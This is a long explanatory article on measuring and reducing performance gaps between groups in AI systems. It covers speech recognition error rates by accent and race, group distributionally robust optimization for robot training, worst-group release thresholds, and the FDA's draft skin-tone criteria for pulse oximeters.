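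The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. If errors were independent, it would transcribe about 49% of eight-word instructions from Black speakers without a mistake, compared with 80% from white speakers. Both shares would be higher in practice because errors tend to cluster, and a robot can often ignore a wrong word. Even so, a gap of under six percentage points per word could be much larger per instruction.

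Ginjala and colleagues' results also include a real case in which a floor criterion and a gap criterion favour different systems. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers, its worst group, but that rate is three times its rate for white speakers. Wav2Vec2-large, an older model, has an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers, but a rule about ratios would favour it because its worst group's rate is only 1.58 times its best group's. The researchers recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap.

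Upgrading to a model with a lower average error rate can increase errors for some speakers. Ginjala and colleagues compared versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings by volunteers with various accents. The overall error rate fell from 12.6% with the medium version to 11.0% with large-v3, but the rate for speakers with Indian accents rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech were added words. It sometimes changed the meaning entirely, transcribing "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". A robot that acts on a wrongly transcribed instruction could do more harm than one that asks the speaker to repeat it.

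Other speech research has found problems similar to Whisper's. In *InterCorrect*, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech model to different groups, combined the resulting versions, and found that a lower average error did not always mean smaller gaps. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites multilingual research in which gaps persisted or widened for the worst-served combinations of groups while the average improved.

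Background noise can also widen the gaps, which matters in a kitchen with an extractor fan running. At a moderate noise level, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones. A maker that tested only in a quiet room would miss this. When the audio was severely damaged, such as by blanking out 30% of it, the relative gaps between ethnic groups shrank, but only because the models did badly for everybody. A maker that looked only at the gaps could mistake this for an improvement.

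Some newer systems take in speech and answer questions directly, which is closer to what a robot has to do. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. A second system's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. Both systems gave wrong answers about 1.9 times as often for the Mandarin-accented voices. In 2020, the ratio between Black and white speakers' error rates was 1.8. These tests measure different things with different speakers, so they do not form a trend. The newer systems make far fewer mistakes, but they still make more of them for some groups of speakers than for others.

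### Choices behind a disaggregated evaluation

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory evaluations by group, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and can support firm conclusions. Most of the well-known evaluations are exploratory. A release threshold needs an evaluation closer to the confirmatory kind, with few groups and plenty of data on each. A maker could use an exploratory test to find the groups most likely to have trouble, then apply the threshold to new results from those groups.

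Developers know how their system's components fit together and can test it before release. Outside evaluators are often more credible, but they can usually see only the system's inputs and outputs, and many get access only once the product is on sale. For outsiders to check a release threshold, the maker has to give them access before release.

Testers can define groups by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. For a household robot, income is a social measure, while the brightness of a room is observable. Observable properties are often closer to the cause of a failure, but they do not directly show whether failures affect people who are already disadvantaged. Barocas and colleagues warn against guessing a person's social group from appearance, since the guess may be wrong or offensive. Asking people is better, although some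 may prefer not to have their group recorded. Barocas and colleagues also recommend testing combinations of groups, which requires more data.

Other differences between the groups can distort the comparison. If the photographs from poor homes are also darker, an evaluation may blame income for a problem with lighting. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- **Use a realistic sample.** The tester takes homes and people as they are. This shows what customers will experience, but not necessarily why.
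- **Hold the other factor constant.** Fair-Speech does this by having everyone read the same sentences. The risk is that a gap may appear only under conditions the test leaves out. Poor lighting, for example, affects face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the difference.
- **Vary the factor and record it.** The tester measures every group in both dim and bright rooms and separates the effects statistically. This gives the clearest answer and costs the most.

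Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, likewise advise analysing speech results in as much detail as possible, using every available variable. This is good for finding problems, but applying a threshold also requires enough test runs in every group.

The data can come from an existing collection, the web, the system's actual use or new volunteers. Collecting new data from volunteers gives the tester the most control, including over consent and payment, but it is expensive and requires more work from the groups that AI systems already serve badly. For a robot that is not yet on sale, data from actual use would have to come from a pilot in people's homes.

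Finally, a maker can make differences between high success rates easier to see by reporting failure rates instead. Barocas and colleagues cite a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100%. A success rate of 98%, for example, looks almost the same as 99% but means twice as many failures.

### From a wrong name to a failed chore

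Naming an object and transcribing a sentence are only parts of a robot's job. Barocas and colleagues note that testing a whole system makes it easier to find the gaps that will harm people, while testing its components makes it easier to find the causes. An error in one component does not always spoil the chore. A robot putting toys in a basket may not need to know what each toy is called. A robot that mistakes soap for cheese can still wipe the shelf around it, but it may put the soap in the fridge if someone asks it to put the food away.

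The effect on chores could be smaller or larger than the gap in recognition. Suppose a task requires a robot to name five objects correctly, with independent errors. With DINOv3's accuracy, it would get all five right 62% of the time in high-income homes (0.909⁵) and 16% of the time in low-income homes (0.696⁵). The 21-point gap per object would become a 46-point gap per task. If the robot could do the same task by shape and position alone, the gap might disappear.

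Few robot studies measure how much recognition errors contribute to task failures in different groups of homes. HomeLoop describes a detector missing a mug in a dark office, but the cause was the lighting rather than the household's country or income. To measure the contribution, a tester could record what the robot saw and heard in each run, then repeat some of the failed runs with the correct object names or instructions supplied. If the robot then succeeded much more often in one group of homes, recognition errors would explain a large part of that group's failures.

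Such a test would have to include the steps before recognition. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face identification system tested only on images in which another system has already detected a face. The test misses people whose faces the other system fails to detect. Similarly, if a robot responds only after it hears its name, a test limited to the instructions that follow would leave out anyone whose pronunciation of the name the robot does not recognise.

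A user can also have a bad experience even when the robot completes the chore. If a robot understands one user immediately and another only at the third attempt, both runs may count as successes. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition failures harmed African American users and made them feel like outsiders. A tester could count how often each user has to repeat an instruction, which takes little extra work once the robot is recording what it hears.

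## Training for the worst group: group distributionally robust optimization

When tests show that a robot does badly in one group of homes, engineers can try to fix the problem in training. Ordinary training often fails to fix it because it optimizes only average performance. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead optimizes performance in the group with the worst results.

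### The objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer on the training examples. For a robot that learns from demonstrations, the loss measures how far the model's predicted movements are from the human demonstrator's.

Write θ for the parameters, L₁(θ), L₂(θ) and so on for the average loss in each group, and p₁, p₂ and so on for each group's share of the training data. The two methods then differ as follows:

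- **Ordinary training** chooses θ to minimise p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + …, the average loss.
- **Group DRO** chooses θ to minimise the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, whatever the groups' shares.

Suppose 95% of the data come from houses and 5% from small flats. One version of the model has a loss of 0.1 in houses and 1.5 in flats, for an average of 0.17. Another has a loss of 0.3 in houses and 0.4 in flats, for an average of 0.305. Ordinary training would select the first version because its average loss is lower, while group DRO would select the second because its largest group loss is 0.4 instead of 1.5.

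### Two updates worked by hand

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that makes group DRO practical for large models. It keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
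2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a fixed step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.5, which is larger than usual but makes the changes easy to see. The algorithm first draws an example from group D, with a loss of 2.0. It multiplies D's weight by e^(0.5 × 2.0), or 2.718, which raises it from 0.25 to 0.680. The weights now total 1.430, and dividing each by this total gives D a weight of 0.475. The second example comes from group A and has a loss of only 0.2, so the algorithm multiplies A's weight by 1.105 before dividing by the new total.

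| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After an example from D with loss 2.0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| After an example from A with loss 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.467 |

The parameter update therefore weights the example from D by 0.475 and the example from A by 0.190. If D's loss stays high, D's weight keeps growing and the updates go mostly toward reducing D's loss. Once D's loss falls below another group's, that group's weight starts to grow relative to D's.

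An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They also proved that it approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

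### Landbirds, waterbirds and their backgrounds

The best-known experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest.

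Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the number of images in each group, although their table swaps the labels for both birds and backgrounds. With the labels corrected, the groups are:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
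| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A model that classified these images by background alone would be right on 95% of them and wrong on every image in the two rare groups. Ordinary training creates little pressure to correct this, because getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image model, by both methods. In the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups had enough images for a reliable result. To calculate the average, they weighted the groups by their shares of the training data. A tester of household robots could do the same, oversampling rare kinds of home without distorting the average.

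| Training settings | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Settings tuned for each method | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

The largest improvements, from 21.3% to 84.6% and from 6.7% to 86.0%, overstate what group DRO achieved. Each compares the two methods under the same training restrictions, which made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups than it was at standard settings. An engineer using ordinary training would not have chosen those restrictions. The last row is the fairer comparison because the researchers tuned the settings for each method. The improvement there is from 63.7% to 91.4%.

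### Why the method needs regularisation

The restrictions in the second and third rows are forms of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One is a penalty for large parameter values. Sagawa and colleagues made it 10,000 times stronger than the standard setting. The other is early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the training images instead of 300.

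Without strong regularisation, a large neural network can memorise its training set. At standard settings, both methods reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every Waterbirds group. Group DRO works by reducing the largest group loss, so it has almost nothing left to improve when every group's loss is close to zero. But memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds in forests does not teach a model to recognise new ones.

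Group DRO still had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on Waterbirds at standard settings, 76.9% to 60.0%. The failure was clearer on CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the model has to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the rarest group.

Strong regularisation prevents a model from fitting every training image, so ordinary training and group DRO result in different trade-offs between groups. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the training images of its worst Waterbirds group, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

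Even with the strong penalty, the group DRO model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C to 4 further improved accuracy in the small groups but reduced it in the large ones.

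### The cost in average accuracy

Compared with ordinary training, group DRO with tuned settings improved accuracy in the rare groups of Waterbirds but raised the average error rate from 3.0% to 6.5%. Most of the extra errors must have been in the two common groups, because the rare groups make up only 5% of the average and group DRO got at least 91.4% right in each of them.

Average accuracy fell less on two other datasets. On CelebA, it fell by 2.0 points while worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9%. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points and worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 77.7%.

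Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how bad the errors are for the people affected. Most owners may hardly notice if their robot fails one more chore a month, but a household where it fails every third chore will probably return it. That seems to me a good reason to accept some loss in average performance, though not an unlimited one. A maker could reduce the loss by collecting more data from the rare homes.

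### Simpler ways to help the rare groups

The simplest alternative to group DRO is to draw equally often from every group during training, which also gives rare groups more influence. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where it reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group and 95.1% on average. It achieved most of group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy with a smaller loss of average accuracy. But on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8% in the worst group, slightly below ordinary training.

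One reason for the difference is that equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, while group DRO adjusts them as the losses change. Group size is a poor guide to which group needs more weight when a small group is easy and a large one is hard. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed set of weights gives the same result as group DRO, but an engineer would have to solve the group DRO problem to find it. For other losses, such weights may not exist. They constructed an example in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and no fixed weights get below 1.0.

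Idrissi and colleagues made a broader comparison, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method on four datasets. Besides equal sampling, they tested an even cruder method, which discards data until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
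| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better than the simpler methods only on MultiNLI. The other differences between the three methods that use group labels are small enough to be due to chance. Discarding data made each pass through the training data about seven times faster. Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. Much of the apparent benefit of group DRO on that dataset therefore came from comparing it with a weak version of ordinary training.

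The same paper's results on model selection matter more for release decisions. During training, engineers produce many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the version with the best average score instead of the best worst-group score, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6% across the four datasets. Ordinary training reached 73.5% when they chose the version by its worst-group score. Measuring each group and choosing by the worst one therefore helped that group more than using group DRO and choosing by the average.

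Last-layer retraining separates the two further. Engineers train the whole model in the ordinary way, then retrain only its final layer on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that the model has often already learned to detect the useful features, such as the shape of a bill, but gives them too little weight in its final decision. Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, a table of results collected from papers, lists a worst-region accuracy of 42.8% for a method of this kind, compared with 31.3% for ordinary training and 31.1% for group DRO. The table includes few details about how the tests were run, so this is only weak evidence that last-layer retraining works better on such images.

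### Satellite images from five world regions

The satellite images come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data as they might in real use. A model sorts the images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it is least accurate, out of five: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

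Group DRO scored 30.8% in the worst region and ordinary training 32.3%. The difference is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so group DRO was probably no worse, but it did not help. Of the other nine datasets, it beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, where a model identifies toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 56.0% to 70.0%, still well below ordinary training's average accuracy of 92.2%.

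The likely explanation is that most of these datasets test a model in conditions missing from its training data, such as new hospitals, new countries or later years. Group DRO improves performance on the worst group in the training data. It can shift training weight from common groups to rare ones, but it cannot supply information about conditions missing from that data.

Data from the new conditions helped much more. When the training data included images from the test distribution, ordinary training reached 48.6% in the worst region, 16 points higher than without them. Household robots will mostly work in homes that were not in their training data, so this suggests collecting demonstrations in more kinds of homes before trying to reweight existing demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's results with different numbers of training environments also support this.

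### Weighting the data that robots learn from

Roboticists have mostly used group DRO to decide how much of each dataset to include in training. In *Re-Mix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) applied it to demonstrations recorded with different robots and in different places. In their main experiment, the groups were 11 datasets with about 350,000 demonstrations in total.

Plain group DRO works badly on such data because a high loss can have two causes. The model may still have a lot to learn from a dataset, or the demonstrations may be so erratic that no model could predict them. Hejna and colleagues therefore first train a reference model in the ordinary way, then subtract its loss from the loss of the model they are training. The difference, called the excess loss, is high only where the model does much worse than the reference model and so can still improve.

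*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), a follow-up to Re-Mix, illustrates the effect with a numerical example. Dataset A is so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.90, and both the reference model and the new model have already reached that level. On dataset B, the reference model has a loss of 0.50 and the new model 0.60, though 0.20 is attainable. Plain group DRO gives more weight to A because its loss is higher, and so concentrates on data from which the model can learn nothing more. The excess loss (the new model's loss minus the reference model's) is 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so Re-Mix gives more weight to B.

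Even the units of measurement can distort the weights that group DRO assigns. Hejna and colleagues replaced the robot's actions in part of a dataset with random numbers and ran group DRO on the random and real parts together. When the random actions were on a larger scale than the real ones, the random part received 94.3% of the weight. After the researchers put both on the same scale, it received 15.8%.

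Re-Mix uses group DRO only to find the weights, then trains the final model in the ordinary way on the reweighted data. On four tasks with two real robot arms, this method outperformed sampling in proportion to dataset size by 38% on average, and weights chosen by human experts by 32%. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the data, the robots succeeded in 33 of 40 runs with Re-Mix's selection, 21 with the experts' selection and 15 with proportional selection.

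These results, however, measure average success rather than success in the worst group. The groups were also datasets, which differ more in robot and laboratory than in type of home. Hejna and colleagues ran one experiment with groups closer to rooms, dividing a collection of 50,000 demonstrations into 32 groups by the scene where they were recorded. Re-Mix made no notable difference on the full collection, which they suggest is because the model could already fit every scene well.

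### A worst group that changed

Sima and colleagues do report results for the worst group. They divided about 9,500 demonstrations into seven groups by robot and task. Compared with giving every group equal weight, their method, ProMix, raised average success from 68.4% to 76.2% and success in the worst group from 51.4% to 68.5%. ProMix finds the weights with a small model and then uses them to train a larger one, which takes 11 hours of processor time instead of the 192 hours that Re-Mix would need for the largest model they tested.

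The method needed both of its safeguards. Removing the reference model leaves plain group DRO, and the worst group then reached only 54.2%. Without the term that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few groups, the worst group reached 48.7%, less than with equal weights.

The worst group also changed. With equal weights it was peg insertion, which rose from 51.4% to 72.3% with ProMix. The new minimum of 68.5% is for either table wiping or mug handling, the two tasks for which Sima and colleagues give no separate results. Since the overall average counts all seven tasks equally, we can calculate that those two averaged about 80.5% with equal weights and 74.9% with ProMix. At least one of them must have got worse, even though both the overall average and the minimum improved.

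Neither a threshold on the average nor a floor criterion would reveal such a decline if the group stayed above the floor. If the robot was already in people's homes, the decline would matter a great deal to the owners in that group. A maker releasing a new version should therefore check the lowest result and also compare the new version with the old one in every group.

### Extra demonstrations that lowered some results

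Adding training data, like reweighting, can help one group and harm another. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found this effect with a robot arm at a table. They varied the object positions, table height and camera position, and scored how far the robot got with each task. Their 2,331 test runs took about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours in total.

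For two of the tasks, setting a cup upright and putting a block in a pot, they then recorded extra demonstrations in configurations where the robot had failed. They retrained it on the old and new data together and repeated the tests. The average score rose on both tasks, and nearly every configuration with new demonstrations improved or stayed the same. But the robot did worse in a few other configurations. Liao and colleagues conclude that collecting more data for one set of conditions may hurt performance in another.

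Only a few configurations got worse, and some of the declines could be chance. They are still relevant to a release test because they did not show up when the researchers averaged the scores by camera position and table height. Every group's average had improved, so a tester who looked only at those groups would have concluded that the new data did no harm.

The gains were also uneven. In the pot task, the robot did worst with a low table and the camera on the right, where the extra demonstrations raised its average score from 1.00 to 1.36 out of 6. With a high table and the same camera, its score rose from 3.83 to 5.68. The gap between the best and worst of the four groups grew from 3.06 to 4.32 points, so the robot got worse by a gap criterion even though its average score rose in all four groups.

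Collecting data where the robot seemed weakest wasn't the best approach either. The researchers compared adding demonstrations at observed failures with adding them at points where a statistical model predicted the worst results. The predicted points had lower scores to begin with, but adding data there raised the overall average less. An engineer can't assume that recording demonstrations in the worst group is the quickest way to improve the robot, or even that group.

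These results come from one robot arm on one table. Homes vary in many more ways, so they create more opportunities for both helpful and harmful side effects, but we can't tell from this experiment how common the harmful ones would be.

### Training for the worst group and requiring a result

Group DRO is a way of building a robot, while a worst-group threshold is a condition for selling it. The tuned Waterbirds models from Sagawa and colleagues show how the two interact. Suppose each model were a product, and the maker had to choose between requiring 95% accuracy on average and requiring at least 90% for every group.

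| Training method | Average | Worst group | 95% average threshold | 90% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | passes | fails |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | passes | fails |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | fails | passes |

Group DRO is the only one of the three methods that would pass the worst-group floor, and it would pass only if the floor applied to the observed rate. The lower confidence bound for its worst group is about 89.6%, just under the floor. A threshold on the average would instead give the maker a reason not to use group DRO.

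A maker can meet a floor without group DRO. It can collect more data, discard some of what it has, choose among versions by their worst-group results, or change the robot, for example by fitting a better camera or a longer arm. Idrissi and colleagues' ordinary training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which would have passed an 80% floor. A release threshold should leave the choice of method to the engineers, since customers care whether the robot works, not how the maker trained it. The maker can then also adopt better methods without a rewrite of the threshold.

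Conversely, a maker can use group DRO and still have a robot that isn't reliable enough to sell. The method minimizes worst-group loss, but the lowest loss it reaches may still be far too high, as with the 30.8% accuracy on satellite images. Low training loss also doesn't guarantee success in a home. The Waterbirds model that scored 76.9% in its worst group on new images had scored 100% in every group on the training images. For robots the gap may be larger, because the loss measures how closely a model imitates a demonstrator's movements, and a small error in grasping a mug can spoil the whole chore.

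Group DRO and a release test also require different information about groups. Standard group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to data in which some labels are missing. A release test needs labels only for the test runs, so the maker could train on millions of videos from homes it knows nothing about and still test the robot by region, type of home or age of user.

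If a maker does both, it should use separate homes for each. Suppose the robot's true success rate in the worst group is exactly 90%. It then has just under a 5% chance of completing 29 runs out of 29. If the engineers train 20 equally good versions and test each with 29 independent runs in that group, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. They could then release that version as proven to exceed 90%, although it is no better than the others. Engineers need worst-group results to choose between versions, as Idrissi and colleagues found, but they should run the release test in homes they have not used for training or for making that choice.

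## Pulse oximeters: a regulator writes a threshold for skin tone

The safety rules for household robots set no minimum result for separate groups of users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted group criteria for a much simpler device, the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate the blood's oxygen level. Many oximeters read too high on dark skin, which can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen. The FDA long judged the devices by a single error figure for all test participants. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed adding limits on how far the error may differ between skin tones.

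### How pigment changes the reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached. An oximeter uses LEDs to shine red and near-infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. The more red light the blood absorbs relative to infrared, the lower the oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

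Skin and bone absorb light too, but only the arteries pulse. The oximeter uses the part of the absorption that rises and falls with the heartbeat, so anything constant should cancel out, including melanin, the pigment in skin.

*Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) explains how skin pigment causes errors in pulse oximeter readings. A red LED emits a band of wavelengths almost 100 nanometres wide. Melanin blocks the shorter wavelengths in this band more than the longer ones, so the light that reaches the blood has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, so the oximeter displays too high a saturation. The error grows as oxygen falls, because more of the haemoglobin then lacks oxygen.

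The researchers imitated melanin with nail polish on a glass slide placed between an oximeter and an artificial finger filled with human blood. The polish lengthened the red LED's average wavelength by about 7 nanometres and raised the readings. It had no such effect on a prototype that used lasers, whose light covers a few nanometres at most. The prototype also had smaller errors than two conventional oximeters in a trial with nine dark-skinned and nine light-skinned volunteers. The trial was small, and some of the researchers work for the prototype's developer, but the bench experiment is good evidence that a pigment can cause this error.

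### Low oxygen behind a reassuring number

In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood taken within ten minutes of each reading. The patients were 276 Black and 1,333 white adults receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital. For oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, the researchers counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

This happened in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed the rates. Among intensive-care patients at 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients. The overall rate in the Michigan readings was 5.3%, which is much closer to the rate for white patients because they supplied nearly four fifths of the readings.

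The study grouped patients by the race they reported, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, also concluded that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. It found too little evidence to determine firmly how much this difference harms their health. Thomas Valley, a lung specialist, told HealthDay (*Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color*, 2026) that a falsely normal reading could lead an ambulance crew to leave someone at home or a doctor to withhold life-saving drugs.

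### Ten participants and one error figure

Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a maker tested its oximeter on at least ten healthy people and collected at least 200 paired oximeter and blood measurements. At least two participants or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, had to have dark skin, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*. The guidance did not define dark skin, and two people are too few to detect a difference caused by pigment, as a Lancet Global Health commission points out in *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*.

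The pass mark was an accuracy root mean square, or Arms, of 3% or less, as *Comparing pulse oximeter performance using a common functional tester versus controlled desaturation* describes. To calculate it, a tester subtracts the true saturation from each reading, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Arms combines the bias, which is the average error, with the scatter of individual errors around that average:

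Arms² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose an oximeter's readings scatter by 2 points for everyone. It has no bias for eight light-skinned participants but reads 5 points too high on average for two dark-skinned ones. If everyone contributes the same number of readings, the average squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 29 = 9, so Arms is exactly 3% and the oximeter passes. For the two dark-skinned participants alone, Arms would be 5.4%.

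Testing more people with dark skin would make such a large bias easier to detect. But a smaller bias can matter too, and it may not show up even when the tester calculates Arms separately for each group.

### A small shift that hid many cases of low oxygen

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied to people with covid-19 at home. For *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, they collected about 11,000 pairs of measurements from 903 intensive-care patients and measured skin colour with a handheld instrument.

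At the same true saturation, the five models read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin. Even this small difference matters because NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the models read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the model, they missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often on dark skin as on light skin.

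Arms, the root-mean-square error, showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. Most of it came from scatter, so a shift of about one percentage point made little difference. Arms also ignores whether a reading is too high or too low, because the errors are squared. All five models read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift on dark skin could bring the reading closer to the true value. At low saturations they read too high, and the shift made the error worse.

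The same shift meant fewer false alarms for patients with dark skin. The worst-served group therefore depended on which error one counted, although missing low oxygen is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

The patients were much sicker than most people who use these devices at home, and poor circulation can increase the effect of skin tone. The hospital evidence is also mixed. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found no clear skin-tone bias in three oximeters, though it could not exclude a small one. Two of the three failed the 2013 pass mark. Older age and low saturation were more strongly associated with falsely high readings than skin tone was, so a regulator that compares only skin tones could overlook a larger problem among older patients.

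### What the FDA proposed

Pologe and colleagues note that researchers have documented the effect of pigments since at least 1987. The FDA issued a public warning in 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024 before publishing its draft in January 2025.

The draft keeps the basic laboratory test. Healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen while testers compare the oximeter's readings with samples of their arterial blood. But the FDA now recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of measurements, with about 20 to 24 pairs per person. It also defines the groups:

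- **Skin-tone bands.** Testers compare each participant's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. They sort participants into shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, with at least 25% of participants in each band. In a study of 150, that means at least 38 people per band.
- **Very dark skin.** At least half of the people in the darkest band must also have very dark skin by an instrument's measurement, so a maker cannot fill the band with its lightest members.
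- **Sex.** Each band must be at least 40% male and at least 40% female.

The instrument measures the skin's lightness, L*, and its yellowness, b*. From these the tester calculates the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

With a yellowness of 15, a lightness of 65 gives an ITA of 45° (light skin), and a lightness of 35 gives −45° (dark skin). The draft sets the limit for very dark skin at −50°. ITA is more precise than matching skin to a chart, but a chart is easier to explain to volunteers. ISO's working group on oximeters chose the same pair of measures for these reasons, according to *Towards achieving even distributions of participant skin tones when verifying pulse oximeter*.

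An oximeter has to meet three criteria:

| What the tester calculates | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% | Type of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for all participants together | under 3% over the whole range | under 3% over the whole range | overall average |
| Largest difference in bias between any two Monk bands | under 3.5 points | under 1.5 points | gap |
| Difference in bias over 100° of ITA, measured where the sensor's light enters the skin | under 3.5 points | under 1.5 points | gap |

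The maker must show each result with statistical confidence, for example with a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely within the limit. The first row resembles a floor but applies to everyone together, and the second and third rows are gap criteria, so the draft contains no floor criterion for any skin-tone band.

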